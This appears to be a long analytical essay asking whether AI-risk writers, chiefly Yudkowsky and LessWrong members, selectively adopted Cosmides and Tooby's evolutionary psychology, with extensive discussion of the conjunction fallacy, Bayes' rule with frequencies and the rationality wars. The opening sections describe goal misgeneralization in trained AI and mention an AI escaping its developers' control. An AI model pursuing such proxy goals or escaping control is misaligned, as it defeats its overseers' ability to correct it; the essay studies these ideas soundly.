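Critics reply that training a neural network is not much like natural selection. A network has a very large number of adjustable values. In gradient training, a computer measures how far the network's output is from what the developers want, calculates which small change to each value would reduce the error, and changes all the values accordingly. Natural selection involves no such calculation. Mutations arise at random, and those that help their carriers reproduce become more common.

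Selection also has much less direct access to the mind than gradient training has to a network. Genes guide the growth of a brain, which then learns for decades from experiences that selection cannot control. Gradient training directly adjusts the weights that determine what a network does. Developers can test the result, notice a problem and change the training, whereas evolution, in Tooby and Cosmides' phrase, works like a "nonforesightful engineer". So one cannot infer from the poor match between fitness and human desires that training will produce an equally poor match.

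But the basic argument does not depend on how the changes come about. Suppose two possible systems have different goals but behave identically in every situation that comes up in training. They will get the same score, whether a computer calculates the changes or they happen by chance. Which system results will depend on something else, such as which is easier to reach by small changes. Sugar and calories went together in the ancestral environment, so seeking sugar and seeking calories would have led to the same behavior there.

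In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco and colleagues showed that gradient training can have this result. They trained an AI on a video game in which the player runs past obstacles to reach a coin, which was always at the far right end of the level. When they moved the coin, the AI often ran past it to the end of the level. It was still good at avoiding obstacles, but it had learned to go right rather than to get the coin.

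For a reader who doubts the comparison with evolution, this experiment is better evidence than anything about taste buds. It also gives the critics some support, because the AI did much better when the researchers moved the coin in a small share of the training levels. Developers can correct a mismatch like this if they think of the relevant situations beforehand. This is harder for situations they cannot safely create in training, such as one in which the AI could really escape their control.

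Human evolution therefore shows that an optimiser can produce capable planners that do not share its criterion. But it provides a reference class of only one case, so it cannot show how often this happens. Yudkowsky and Soares need other reasons for their confidence that AI training will have the same result.

### Testing claims about adaptations

A different objection is that adaptive explanations are too easy to invent. The biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin raised it in 1979, and it is still a standard complaint about evolutionary psychology. Not every feature of an organism is there because it was useful. Bones, for example, are white because they contain calcium salts, which make them hard and also happen to be white, but someone could probably still invent a purpose for the colour.

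Tooby and Cosmides answer that adaptationists have often predicted facts that nobody yet knew. William Harvey, for example, discovered the circulation of the blood by asking why veins have valves. They admit that the charge could apply when a researcher starts from a known trait and works backwards to its function, but say that this approach also leads to new predictions. Most of their examples come from physiology and vision, however, where a mechanism's function is much easier to establish than it is for jealousy or grief.

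Tooby and Cosmides's best psychological example is probably incest avoidance. The anthropologist Edward Westermarck proposed that people lose sexual interest in those they lived closely with as small children. In the ancestral environment, those would mostly have been siblings. If this is the mechanism, it should also affect unrelated children who grow up together. Tooby and Cosmides cite studies that found such a distaste among people who had shared a children's house on an Israeli kibbutz, and among people who married someone their family had adopted at a young age. Neither group had a genetic reason for it. A misfire like this is useful evidence because it distinguishes a mechanism that responds to a particular cue from an organism that somehow tracks its own fitness.

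Yudkowsky is more relaxed about explanations that come after the facts. He points out that under Bayes' rule, data count the same whether they arrived before or after the hypothesis. Scientists insist on predictions because people who already know the answer can easily adjust what their theory implies. That is correct, but Gould and Lewontin complained about this same problem, and stating a prior does not remove it.

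Neither argument about AI depends on many of these disputed explanations. The first requires that human emotions rely on complex machinery with a particular history, and the second requires that selection produced people who want things other than fitness. If our liking for sweetness were a by-product of some other adaptation, the second argument would be no weaker, because selection would then have given people a desire that had never served fitness.

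## What AI risk writers said about human reasoning

In *Two draft papers*, an email to several mailing lists, Yudkowsky (2006) asked readers to look for gross mistakes in two chapters he had written for a book on global catastrophes. He cites Tooby and Cosmides on the unity of human psychology in the chapter on AI, but not in the chapter on errors of judgment, a subject they had also written about. That chapter doesn't cite Gigerenzer either. But Yudkowsky had already taught Bayes' rule with counts by then, and members of LessWrong later argued about the 1996 paper itself.

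### The chapter on biases

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, calls the findings of the heuristics and biases programme highly relevant to anyone who assesses such risks. He covers ten subjects: availability, hindsight, rare events with enormous effects, the conjunction fallacy, confirmation bias, anchoring, the tendency to judge risks by a general good or bad feeling, neglect of scale, overconfidence, and the reluctance of bystanders to act. He does not cover base-rate neglect or mention the medical diagnosis problem. He warns that he has room for only a small part of the field, so the omission is little evidence of his opinion of the problem, but it does mean that Cosmides and Tooby's own experiments contradict nothing in the chapter.

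The work Cosmides and Tooby cited from other researchers on the conjunction fallacy and overconfidence is more of a challenge. But much of Yudkowsky's evidence does not concern the probability of a single event, as these examples from the chapter show.

| Subject | Example | What people had to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Whether more English words start with R or have R as their third letter | A frequency |
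| Hindsight | Whether a flood at a drawbridge had been foreseeable | The probability of one event |
| Conjunction fallacy | The Linda problem | The probability of one case |
| Anchoring | The percentage of African countries in the United Nations, after seeing a random number | A proportion |
| Neglect of scale | How much to pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds | A sum of money |
| Overconfidence | A range that is 98% certain to contain a figure, such as US egg production | Confidence in one answer |

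The people asked about birds offered an average of $80, $78 and $88, so the amount hardly changed as the number of birds rose a hundredfold. Rewording probabilities would not fix this, because the question contains none. In another study people misjudged frequencies themselves, estimating that accidents kill as many people as disease, when disease kills about 16 times as many. A reader who fully accepted the frequentist hypothesis could therefore still accept most of the chapter.

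Yudkowsky expects some readers to suspect that the results would disappear if the experiments were changed. He replies: "The obvious manipulations have already been tried, and the results found to be robust." He has good grounds for saying this about anchoring, since researchers had tried paying people for accuracy and telling them to ignore the anchor, with little or no effect. But he does not discuss asking for frequencies instead of probabilities, which is also an obvious manipulation.

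Elsewhere he does use an argument very like Cosmides and Tooby's. He says films such as *Terminator* influence people's expectations about AI because the ancestral environment had no moving pictures, and whatever you saw there with your own eyes was true. Cosmides and Tooby make the same point about percentages, which also did not exist while the mind was evolving.

### The conjunction fallacy and detailed forecasts

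Yudkowsky presents the Linda problem in its original wording, in which 89% of students ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" above "bank teller". To show why this ranking is wrong, he switches to a count: "Imagine a sample of 1000 women". More of them must be bank tellers than feminist bank tellers. He evidently expects the frequency version to be easier to grasp, but doesn't mention that experimenters had found that it was.

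Instead he writes that the fallacy "has survived all experimental tests meant to disprove it". He supports this with an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman about a die with four green faces and two red ones. They told 125 students that the die would be rolled 20 times, and that they would win $25 if the sequence they chose appeared in the results. The choices included RGRRR and GRGRRR. The longer sequence contains the shorter one, so it can never appear without it, but 65% of the students bet on the longer one, which looks more typical of a mostly green die. In 100 series of 20 rolls, the shorter sequence should appear about 13 times and the longer one about 8 times.

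This is good evidence that the fallacy is more than a misunderstanding. The students only had to pick a sequence, so their interpretation of "probable" did not matter, and they had no reason to make assumptions about a bank teller's politics. But the experiment does not test whether frequencies help. Each student considered one series of rolls, and nobody asked them how many of 100 series would contain each sequence.

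The 1983 paper from which Yudkowsky took the die experiment also contains the health survey, in which far fewer people made the error when they estimated counts. Mellers and colleagues published their mixed results on frequency versions of the Linda problem in 2001, five years before his draft. His sentence is defensible if it means that nobody had explained away the original result, but a reader who took it to mean that rewording the question makes little difference would be badly misled.

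The fallacy matters to him because forecasts of catastrophe are usually told as stories. At a congress on forecasting, Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of professional analysts how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group how likely a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same suspension was. The second group gave higher probabilities, although its scenario required an extra event.

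Someone sympathetic to Cosmides and Tooby could object that these were single-event probabilities, but that objection doesn't apply to another of Yudkowsky's examples, which asked for prices rather than probabilities. Business students about to travel to Bangkok said how much they would pay for terrorism insurance, and they still valued the more specific policies more highly. On average, one group offered $17.19 for cover on the flight home, another $13.90 for cover on both flights, and a third $7.44 for cover on the whole trip.

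Yudkowsky concludes that people tend to overestimate the chance that several things will all happen, and underestimate the chance that at least one of them will. If seven independent events each have a 90% chance, the chance that all seven happen is about 48%. If each has a 10% chance, the chance that at least one happens is about 52%. He puts human extinction in the second category, because it could result from any of the dangers in the book or from something nobody has foreseen.

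This arithmetic is sound, and it applies to detailed stories of disaster as well as to detailed reassurances. Yudkowsky admits that he once gave a 90% chance that someone would develop AI between 2005 and 2025, with a peak in 2018, an estimate he later considered "complete gibberish". He also warns that people who learn about biases can become worse reasoners if they look for them only in arguments they dislike.

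### Overconfident experts

On overconfidence, Yudkowsky reports a study by Alpert and Raiffa in which people gave ranges that they were 98% sure contained the right answer. About 20 of 1,000 answers should have fallen outside the ranges, but 426 did. Gigerenzer explains overconfidence by saying that quiz writers choose misleading questions. This might account for part of such a result, but Yudkowsky does not consider it.

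The explanation works less well for a study of doctors that he also cites, because no quiz writer had picked the patients. The doctors estimated the probability of pneumonia for 1,531 patients who had come in with a cough. Among the patients they thought most likely to have it, with an average estimate of 88%, fewer than 20% did. Perhaps the doctors exaggerated because missing a case of pneumonia is worse than ordering an unnecessary X-ray, but that would be a different defence from Gigerenzer's.

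Yudkowsky's advice about experts uses frequencies, though he doesn't describe it that way. He suggests that when an expert puts the odds of something at a million to one without actuarial data or a well-tested model, the true figure is probably more like 20 to 1. He reasons that experts who make such claims are wrong far more than one time in a million. He treats the expert's statement as one of a reference class of equally confident statements and asks how often they fail. Anyone who had learned from Gigerenzer that people judge their overall record better than their single answers might give the same advice.

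### Objections to the Linda problem

Yudkowsky heard objections to the conjunction fallacy before the chapter came out. In May 2006 he posted its section on Linda to SL4, a mailing list about the future of AI. Loosemore (2006), in *The Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy*, replied that in ordinary conversation people would take "Linda is a bank teller" to mean that she is a bank teller and not a feminist. That August Yudkowsky dismissed this as an "old, old, old alternative hypothesis" that experiments had refuted many times.

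The version Yudkowsky had posted in May offered only two statements, which makes the contrast between them obvious and so encourages Loosemore's reading. His draft of 31 August 2006, dated six days after his reply, has all eight statements, and in it he raises Loosemore's reading himself before rejecting it. Both men had a point, since some people do read the statement that way, but most still made the error when Tversky and Kahneman ruled that reading out.

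Yudkowsky gave a longer answer on 20 September 2007 in a blog post, *Conjunction Controversy (Or, How They Nail It Down)*. According to a summary on the LessWrong wiki, the moral is that scientists are generally smart, so a reader who thinks of another interpretation should ask how the researchers distinguished it from their own. Yudkowsky does this by going through several experiments. One is the bet on Linda, which most people got wrong. Another compared how probable people thought each statement was with how closely other people thought it resembled Linda. In *Debating the conjunction fallacy*, Jason Collins quotes Yudkowsky as reporting a correlation of 0.99 between the two and concluding that the conventional interpretation "has been nearly absolutely nailed down".

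The correlation is less decisive than it looks because people's rankings would also follow resemblance very closely if they took "probable" to mean "plausible", as Hertwig and Gigerenzer think. The bet is better evidence because it gives people a reason to care about what will actually happen. A commenter on the post argues similarly that people who misinterpret the experiment misinterpret real life in the same way, and "They still lose the bet." That is true if the mistake is about the world, but it need not be true if people only misunderstood what a psychologist meant by a word, since not every decision depends on understanding a psychologist's wording.

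The post became the standard answer on LessWrong. When *The conjunction fallacy does not exist* later appeared there, a commenter referred readers to the earlier post for further evidence.

Critics outside the forum objected too. The New Atlantis (2009), a journal about technology and society, reported on a talk about biases that Yudkowsky gave at the Singularity Summit in New York. Its reporter called the conjunction fallacy "a ridiculous example", arguing that plausible does not mean probable. This resembles Hertwig and Gigerenzer's explanation, although the reporter used it to attack Yudkowsky's competence rather than to defend human reasoning. The objection does little to answer Yudkowsky's warning about forecasts, because if details make people more willing to believe that something will happen, they may prepare for the wrong dangers whether they call it plausible or probable.

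### Teaching Bayes' rule with counts

Yudkowsky's best-known piece of teaching, the 2003 online essay *An Intuitive Explanation of Bayes' Theorem*, gives a different impression of his attitude to frequencies. It starts with a problem in which 1% of women who have routine screening at forty have breast cancer. The test is positive for 80% of those who have it and 9.6% of those who don't. He reports that only about 15% of doctors can work out the chance that a woman with a positive result has cancer, and cites Gigerenzer and Hoffrage among his sources.

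He then restates the problem in natural frequencies, which are counts from a single sample, divided into subgroups without rescaling. Of 10,000 women, 100 have cancer, and 80 of these test positive. Of the 9,900 without cancer, about 950 test positive. So 80 of the 1,030 women who test positive have cancer, or 7.8%. He reports that 46% of doctors solve this version.

Yudkowsky also explains why the format helps, with an example of eggs that may contain pearls. Someone who opens 100 eggs might find pearls in 40, of which 12 are painted blue, and nothing in the other 60, of which 6 are blue. That person has seen twice as many blue eggs with pearls as without, and these counts already reflect the base rate. This is Kleiter's point about natural sampling, and it holds whether or not the mind evolved a mechanism for using counts. Yudkowsky recommends natural frequencies for real doctors but thinks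 they would not be enough, because about half of people still get the answer wrong.

So he knew by 2003 that frequencies help, and knew some of Gigerenzer's work. Ignorance of the research therefore can't explain why he didn't mention them in the chapter on biases. He had adopted the technique and part of the reasoning behind it, but not Cosmides and Tooby's conclusion that people are good intuitive statisticians when they receive information in the right form. His own figure of 46% gave him a reason to be less optimistic than they were, since 76% of their students had solved the medical diagnosis problem with counts.

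### LessWrong on fast and frugal heuristics

LessWrong's members discussed the rival school more openly, in posts about rationality that mostly had no bearing on whether AI is dangerous. In December 2009, Kaj Sotala's post *Fundamentally Flawed, or Fast and Frugal?* summarised a 1996 paper by Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein. Sotala complained that discussions on the site usually treated human cognition as badly designed. Gigerenzer and Goldstein thought it might make excellent use of limited time and knowledge.

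Their main example is a procedure called Take the Best, for deciding which of two cities is larger. If you recognise only one of the cities, you choose that one. If you recognise neither, you guess. If you recognise both, you think of the most reliable cue you know, such as whether a city has a football team. If that cue favours one city, you choose it. Otherwise, you move on to another cue. You never weigh the cues against one another, and you ignore any that come after the deciding one.

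Gigerenzer and Goldstein simulated 500 people with different amounts of knowledge, who compared all 3,403 possible pairs of 83 cities. Take the Best was right 65.8% of the time, as often as the best of five more thorough methods. One of the five was multiple regression, which calculates how much weight to give each cue. But a version of Take the Best that picked cues at random was right 64.5% of the time. Choosing cues carefully helped so little that the task may simply be one where crude methods do well. A commenter asked for a similar contest on a wider range of realistic problems.

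Sotala doubted that human reasoning was anywhere near optimal, but thought Gigerenzer's side deserved "a bit more attention than it has had here so far". Another commenter replied with an evolutionary argument from *The Wisdom of Nature*, a work on human enhancement by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. The argument is that the mind evolved for one environment and people now use it in another, where accurate information is easy to get but takes careful analysis. Yudkowsky reasons the same way about the taste for sugar, and the argument shows that one can take evolution seriously and still distrust human judgment. Someone else speculated that the first advanced AIs might also need rough shortcuts and have biases of their own.

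### The argument that people are natural frequentists

Matt Simpson argued for the frequentist hypothesis in a 2010 LessWrong post, *So You Think You're a Bayesian?* He took most of his evidence from Gigerenzer, including the frequency version of the Linda problem and the medical diagnosis results. He also cited an experiment on overconfidence in which people's confidence in their individual answers was 13.8 percentage points too high, but their estimates of how many they had got right were 2.4 points too low. In a repeat, the figures were 15.4 points too high and 4.2 points too low. Simpson concluded that people are "natural frequentists". He noted that Yudkowsky himself explained Bayes' theorem using relative frequencies.

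Many readers recognised the description. One said he could not follow even simple probability problems until he turned them into frequencies, and another taught Bayes' rule by drawing crowds of stick figures. A third pointed out that nobody rewords problems for you in real life, so you have to learn to convert them yourself. This limits what the experiments can offer, but it is also a good reason to teach the technique.

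Other readers objected to the theory. One asked how frequencies could explain anchoring, in which a random number affects people's estimates of quantities that aren't probabilities. Another suggested that the frequency version of the medical problem helps only because it states the information in a form closer to the question. A commenter quoted Gilovich and Griffin's summary of the mixed evidence. Commenters also discussed Hertwig's criticism of Kahneman's experiment and the collaboration that followed. Simpson added a warning that his view was controversial among researchers, and later a note that he no longer held it.

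These readers considered a strong version of the hypothesis, looked up the replies, and mostly came away unconvinced. The post's author changed his mind. Their discussion covered more of the evidence on frequencies than Yudkowsky's published chapter had.

A 2011 series on the site about philosophy treated the subject much more briefly. It introduced evolutionary psychology at length as a source of human intuitions, with dozens of references, but had only one sentence on reasoning, to the effect that many researchers think people are poor at formal logic and Bayesian inference but have a kind of "ecological rationality". This is the view that one should assess reasoning by how well it fits the environment in which people use it. A footnote credited Tooby and Cosmides. The sentence is half right about their view, since they disputed the claim that people are poor at Bayesian reasoning in their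 1996 paper.

### The thread of September 2011

In September 2011 a member of LessWrong wrote that he could find nothing on the site about the dispute between Kahneman and Tversky's school and that of Cosmides, Tooby and Gigerenzer. He called this "a curious gap", because the site was about human rationality and the two schools disagreed about how rational humans are. He had missed both Sotala's post and Simpson's.

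He had no sympathy for Cosmides and Tooby's position, though, and hoped that somebody could make it sound plausible. He thought they had given their students the answers through leading questions and pictures. He also thought they implied that "rational" could only mean whatever the human brain does. Another commenter agreed that students in the experiments had to do little more than copy numbers from the text.

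The complaint is reasonable about the version in which students marked squares on a grid, because following the instructions did much of the sorting for them. It is wrong about the other versions, since students who read only counts, without any leading questions, did as well as those who first answered four extra questions. Cosmides and Tooby also judged answers by Bayes' rule, the same standard their opponents used, so they did not define rationality as whatever the brain does.

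A third commenter defended the paper by reading it as a more modest claim, that the question of which mechanisms people use should be reopened and that people are somewhat more rational than Kahneman and Tversky thought. On this reading, Cosmides and Tooby only had to show that psychologists had been too quick to rule out Bayesian calculation. This is close to what the paper claims, and the commenter could defend it this way without believing that people have a mechanism for such calculations.

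A later exchange explains part of the resistance. One member said that LessWrong tended to side with the heuristics and biases programme, while he was more persuaded by Pinker and by Samuels and Stich. Another member replied that the two schools had indeed exaggerated their disagreement, but that Gigerenzer judged reasoning by a different standard, and that "LessWrong follows the Standard Picture". The philosopher Edward Stein had used this term for the view that being rational means reasoning by the rules of logic, probability and decision theory.

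The member who defended the Standard Picture said that a quick rule of thumb can still be the best method for a person with little time, because the standard for judging an answer is different from the method one should use to reach it. Take the Best would then be a good method because it comes close to the right answers with little effort. This view is compatible with much of Gigerenzer's work, but not with his claim that people cannot be wrong about the probability of a single event. Several people on the site found that claim absurd. One wrote that someone who is 99.99% sure that the sun will turn into a chocolate cake tomorrow is surely making a mistake.

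As of late 2026, nobody appears to have argued in print that AI risk writers kept Cosmides and Tooby's account of goals but dropped their account of reasoning. Loosemore and the reporter for the New Atlantis objected to the conjunction fallacy, but neither mentioned what Yudkowsky had taken from evolutionary psychology. The forum members who noticed a preference for Kahneman and Tversky were discussing LessWrong's view of rationality and did not connect it with the site's arguments about an AI's goals.

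## Whether it is inconsistent to accept one account and not the other

AI risk writers who accept Cosmides and Tooby's account of goals but pass over their account of reasoning could be inconsistent in two ways. They might have accepted premises that commit them to both accounts, or they might have trusted evolutionary arguments only when they liked the result.

### One shared premise

Both accounts start from the premise that natural selection fits mechanisms to past environments, and that the mechanisms go on working in the same way when the environment changes. The argument about goals adds two more:

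1. Selection favours organisms that reproduce, but it gives them mechanisms that respond to particular cues, and not the aim of reproducing.
2. A cue that once went together with reproductive success can later come apart from it.

People may therefore want things that do nothing for their reproduction. Extending this argument to AI requires the further premise that training also favours systems by a criterion without ensuring that they adopt it as their goal.

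The argument about reasoning needs different additions:

1. Ancestral people often had to make judgments under uncertainty, and those who judged more accurately left more descendants.
2. Their information came as counts of events.
3. Nothing about brains prevented them from evolving a mechanism that uses counts correctly.
4. The necessary mutations occurred, and no cruder method worked nearly as well.

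If all of this is true, people should have mechanisms that take in frequencies and follow rules of probability.

Neither conclusion implies the other. If a species judged every risk by a vague impression and had appetites that no longer helped it reproduce, the account of goals would be true of it and the frequentist hypothesis would be false. A species that kept accurate counts and consciously tried to have as many descendants as possible would fit the frequentist hypothesis but not the account of goals.

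A writer can therefore accept the shared premise and still reject the frequentist hypothesis by doubting any of its four additional premises. The last is the easiest to doubt, because we have no record of how well cruder methods worked for foragers.

The number of premises matters too. Suppose, to use made-up numbers, that someone is 90% sure of the shared premise, 95% sure of each of the two premises about goals, and 80% sure of each of the four about reasoning, each time assuming the earlier premises are true. That person should be about 81% sure that all the premises of the argument about goals are true (0.9 × 0.95 × 0.95), but only about 37% sure that all the premises of the argument about reasoning are (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). They could therefore believe one account and doubt the other without contradiction. Experiments can raise the lower figure, but not by much if counts would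 also help people for reasons unrelated to evolution.

The two accounts also fit together well. On Cosmides and Tooby's view, someone who misjudges a percentage is applying a sound mechanism to input it did not evolve to process. That person is executing an adaptation in surroundings it doesn't suit, like someone with a sweet tooth in a modern supermarket. Yudkowsky could have used the frequentist hypothesis as another example of his point about adaptation-executers.

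### The charge of selective trust

To explain overeating, Yudkowsky starts from what the ancestral environment supplied, works out what sort of mechanism would have suited it, and treats the modern harm as the result of a good mechanism in a bad setting. Cosmides and Tooby explain errors about percentages the same way. A critic could make the more serious complaint that Yudkowsky trusted this method when it pointed to strange goals, but when it pointed to competent reasoning, he turned to a school of research that mostly collected errors.

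Cosmides and Tooby regard the study of the mechanisms behind our desires and the study of those behind our judgments of chance as parts of one project. In *The theoretical foundations of evolutionary psychology*, Tooby and Cosmides (2015) say the first long-term goal of evolutionary psychology is to map universal human nature, by which they mean building tested models of all our evolved adaptations, including those that process information.

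The critic can add that the neglected account had better evidence. Cosmides and Tooby tested their claim about reasoning on 425 students, varying the wording one element at a time, while Yudkowsky's evidence about grief was a correlation between two curves. Anyone who trusts evolutionary reasoning should trust it most where someone has run a controlled experiment.

This is not a strong objection, because the argument about AI relies on the method much less than the frequentist hypothesis does. People's use of contraception is enough to show that selection did not give them the goal of reproducing, even if we don't know what any particular desire evolved to do. For the frequentist hypothesis, Cosmides and Tooby use the method to predict a specific mechanism and the format of its input. It is reasonable to trust the method for a rough conclusion about what selection failed to do while being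 wary of detailed conclusions about what it built.

But Yudkowsky sometimes went beyond rough conclusions. His argument about films relies on the same kind of inference as Cosmides and Tooby's argument about percentages. Since he accepted that inference for films and assured readers that psychologists had tried the obvious changes to their experiments, he should have mentioned that one of those changes was to replace percentages with counts. The omission is a fault in how he presented the evidence, but it doesn't make his two beliefs incompatible.

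### A question nobody evolved to answer

The best defence of the AI risk writers comes from the frequentist hypothesis, which predicts that people will do badly when asked for the probability of a single event. Cosmides and Tooby write that we can't expect any mechanism to produce an answer it did not evolve to produce. For example, we can ask "How much do you like it?" about a salad or a boyfriend, but a mechanism that is good at choosing nutritious food will not choose a good husband.

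Whether advanced AI will cause a catastrophe is a question about a single event. Nobody knows how many civilisations have built such systems and survived. One could use a broader reference class, such as new technologies, past predictions of doom, or species that met a more intelligent competitor. But the question belongs to all of these classes, just as Mrs. X belonged to three groups of women, and they would give very different figures. So a reader could accept everything in the 1996 paper and still agree with Yudkowsky that people should distrust their intuitions about AI.

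Rewording the question as one about frequency does not solve this. People asked "In how many of 1,000 worlds like ours does AI cause a catastrophe?" would answer from the same hunch as before, because nobody has observed the other 999 worlds. The wording might help them be consistent, since it makes it easy to see that the worlds in which an AI escapes and then causes a catastrophe can't outnumber the worlds in which an AI escapes. But it gives them no information about how many of either there are.

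A complaint by Gigerenzer unintentionally strengthens the defence. In *The rationality wars*, a personal history of the dispute, Gigerenzer (2024) blames much of the change in psychologists' view of human judgment on a change in their experiments. In 1966 Tversky and Ward Edwards gave 24 people 1,000 trials each to learn from, using a device that produced random events, in individual sessions of about an hour. With Kahneman, Tversky moved to written questions about hypothetical cases, which took a few minutes and gave people no opportunity to learn. Gigerenzer is right that such questions are a poor basis for conclusions about human judgment in general. But they may be the better guide to how people judge the danger from AI, because anyone doing that is in much the same position, with a written description of something that has not happened and no feedback.

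The defence works less well for the everyday errors that Yudkowsky also cites. The doctors who overestimated the chance of pneumonia were judging single patients, so the hypothesis would predict mistakes. But they had seen many patients with coughs and could have compared their estimates with a count of how many had pneumonia. The hypothesis suggests this remedy in such cases, and a reader who learns only that experts are overconfident will miss it.

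The hypothesis does not apply to other examples, such as how much people would pay to save birds, so Yudkowsky did not need to defend citing them.

The hardest examples are those in which people misjudged frequencies, since the hypothesis seems to predict that they would do well. In one, people judged whether more English words start with R or have it as their third letter. Gigerenzer reports that he and his colleagues published the first and still the only attempt to replicate that study, in 1998, and found no systematic effect of availability. This is a reason for caution about a famous result, but Gigerenzer is on one side of the dispute, and his own experiment with Hertwig on words ending in "ing" did find that ease of recall affects estimates.

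People's overestimates of accidental deaths are easier to reconcile with the hypothesis. A mental mechanism for counting events can count only those a person sees or hears about, and newspapers report a far larger share of deaths from accidents than of deaths from disease. A person might therefore keep an accurate count of a very misleading sample. The hypothesis could still be true in that case, but the person's judgment would be no more reliable, and Yudkowsky was writing about whether such judgments are reliable.

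The defence also creates a problem for the AI risk writers. If people have no mechanism for judging the chance of an unprecedented catastrophe, a confident prediction of disaster deserves as little trust as a confident reassurance.

### Do the two schools really disagree?

The philosophers Richard Samuels, Stephen Stich and Michael Bishop argue in *Ending the Rationality Wars* that there is little need to choose between the schools. They separate each side's core claims from its rhetoric. They define a core claim as one that is central to the research, has at least plausible support from the evidence, and is endorsed by its advocates when they are being careful.

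The core claims of the heuristics and biases programme are that people misjudge many problems involving uncertainty and that heuristics explain many of these errors. The evolutionary psychologists' core claims are that people judge many such problems correctly and that evolved mechanisms explain many of these successes. These claims can all be true, because each is only about "many" cases. The conflict comes from exaggerations, such as the claim that people have only faulty heuristics, or that natural selection equipped them so well that nobody need worry about irrationality.

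Samuels, Stich and Bishop also argue that the evolutionary psychologists are committed to the existence of errors, because Cosmides and Tooby's claim that counts improve people's reasoning makes sense only if it was worse without them. Gigerenzer has spent years teaching doctors to use counts. By his own account, about 80% of the 1,000 gynaecologists he taught could not at first interpret a positive mammogram, and nearly all could after an hour.

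They accept that some real disputes remain, including whether the experimenters' problems have a single correct answer. In a 1973 experiment, Kahneman and Tversky told one group that psychologists had written descriptions of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and that the group would see some of these, chosen at random. They told another group that the numbers were reversed. One description, of a man named Dick, contained nothing that bore on his profession, so the first group should have put the probability that he was an engineer at 30%, and the second at 70%. The median answer in both groups was 50%. Gigerenzer objects that the experimenters had invented the descriptions rather than drawing them at random. That would excuse the answers only if people suspected it, and they had been told the opposite.

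Another dispute, about whether labels such as "representativeness" explain anything, was still unsettled when Hertwig and Kahneman ran their joint experiments. The dispute that matters most for AI is about whether a single event has a probability at all. Gigerenzer had argued that judgments of single events are meaningless to a frequentist and so can't violate probability theory. Samuels, Stich and Bishop reply that people would then be making a different mistake. If the question about Linda's job is meaningless, it is wrong to answer it with a number, just as it is wrong to answer "Is Linda taller than?" with "yes" instead of "Huh?" Samuels, Stich and Bishop add that if people found the question meaningless and answered only to be polite, their answers would be more or less random, whereas most people make the same error.

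This is a good reply to the claim that the question has no meaning, but it does not answer Hertwig and Gigerenzer's explanation that people give the question a different meaning. If most people take "probable" to mean "plausible", their answers will all tend in the same direction and still make sense.

Gigerenzer complains that the philosophers "missed the very point". In his view, they asked only how far people fall short of a standard, when the dispute was about which standard to use. This is a little unfair, since they list disagreements about how to apply and interpret probability theory, but it identifies a weakness in their method. They take several standards, including the rules of logic and probability, accuracy, and the best performance possible within a mind's limits. For each one, they ask whether the schools disagree about how well people meet it, and they find no disagreement.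 Two schools could pass this test and still disagree about which standard people ought to meet.

The AI risk writers could therefore have accepted the core claims of both schools, but they left one out. They did have to take a side on which standard to use and on what single-event probabilities mean.

### Probability theory or fit to an environment

Yudkowsky does not explain why he relied on one school, so any account of his reasons is an inference. He and the members of LessWrong may have judged reasoning by probability theory and had little interest in how well it fits an environment. If so, we would expect them to welcome frequencies as a way to get the right answer while still calling wrong answers errors, and they did both. Yudkowsky taught Bayes' rule with counts, and when a forum member asked why the site sided with Kahneman and Tversky, another named the Standard Picture as the reason.

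This explains their coolness towards ecological rationality better than it explains their neglect of the 1996 experiments, which used Bayes' rule as the standard. Cosmides and Tooby later moved away from that standard, and by 2021 they were arguing that a choice can be rational only in relation to a goal. Eating charcoal is irrational if you are hungry, but sensible if you have just swallowed poison. They saw no justification for measuring the human mind against logic, probability theory or economics, because people developed those tools for goals that had no part in shaping the mind. They argued for judging a mechanism by how well it solves the problem it evolved to solve, using the information available at the time.

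The Center for Evolutionary Psychology illustrates this approach with a bird choosing between two places to feed. Suppose both supply 200 seeds a day on average, one steadily and the other with large swings. A bird that needs 100 seeds to survive until tomorrow should choose the steady place, but one that needs 300 should gamble, since the steady place won't supply enough. The same idea may explain Tversky and Kahneman's result about a disease that threatens 600 people. When they described the options as 400 deaths for certain or a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths, most participants gambled. When they described the same options as saving 200 people for certain or having a one-third chance of saving all 600, most chose certainty. According to the Center, Sandeep Mishra and Larry Fiddick found that this reversal disappears if the problem states how many people must be saved, and that when it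 doesn't, the wording changes how many people participants feel they have to save.

This makes the reversal much easier to explain, but it doesn't fully excuse it. The two descriptions have the same outcomes, and critics can say that wording should not affect how many lives people feel obliged to save.

The 2021 standard offers little guidance for judging the danger from AI, since no ancestor faced that problem. Cosmides and Tooby allow that the formal tools of scientists and mathematicians are useful for evolutionarily new problems. Their account of goals gives another reason to prefer those tools. If people are adaptation-executers, their goals differ from what natural selection favors. Someone who wants to know whether AI is dangerous has no reason to judge her reasoning by how well it helped her ancestors reproduce. So a person who accepts Cosmides and Tooby's account of goals has good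 reason to reject their later standard of rationality, at least as advice about how to think.

Probability theory is not a sufficient standard either. Gigerenzer (2019), in *Axiomatic rationality and ecological rationality*, doubts that breaking its rules does people much harm. He and two colleagues found more than 100 studies of people who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, but none in which anyone had been exploited by being made to pay for each exchange in the circle, which is the usual warning about such preferences. In another study, of 133 economists' beliefs about prostate cancer screening, those with consistent beliefs were no more likely to have true ones.

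Gigerenzer acknowledges that a lack of evidence for costs does not show that there are none. Few of the studies looked for them, and nobody can lose money in this way unless somebody else tries to take it. The result about the economists is more relevant to AI, because Yudkowsky worried that people would misjudge the danger, and beliefs can be wrong even when they satisfy every rule of probability.

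### Degrees of belief about unprecedented events

The writers may also have preferred Kahneman and Tversky's school because they needed to talk about the probability of things that have never happened. If so, they would use single-event probabilities freely and have no patience with the claim that these are meaningless. Yudkowsky's forecasts fit the first prediction, and the forum's reaction to Gigerenzer fits the second. They would have no reason to avoid frequencies in other contexts, and they didn't.

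But this need gave them a reason to disagree with Gigerenzer but not with Cosmides and Tooby, who took no side on what probability means. Someone could believe that the mind works on frequencies and still think it makes sense to give a 10% chance to an event without precedent.

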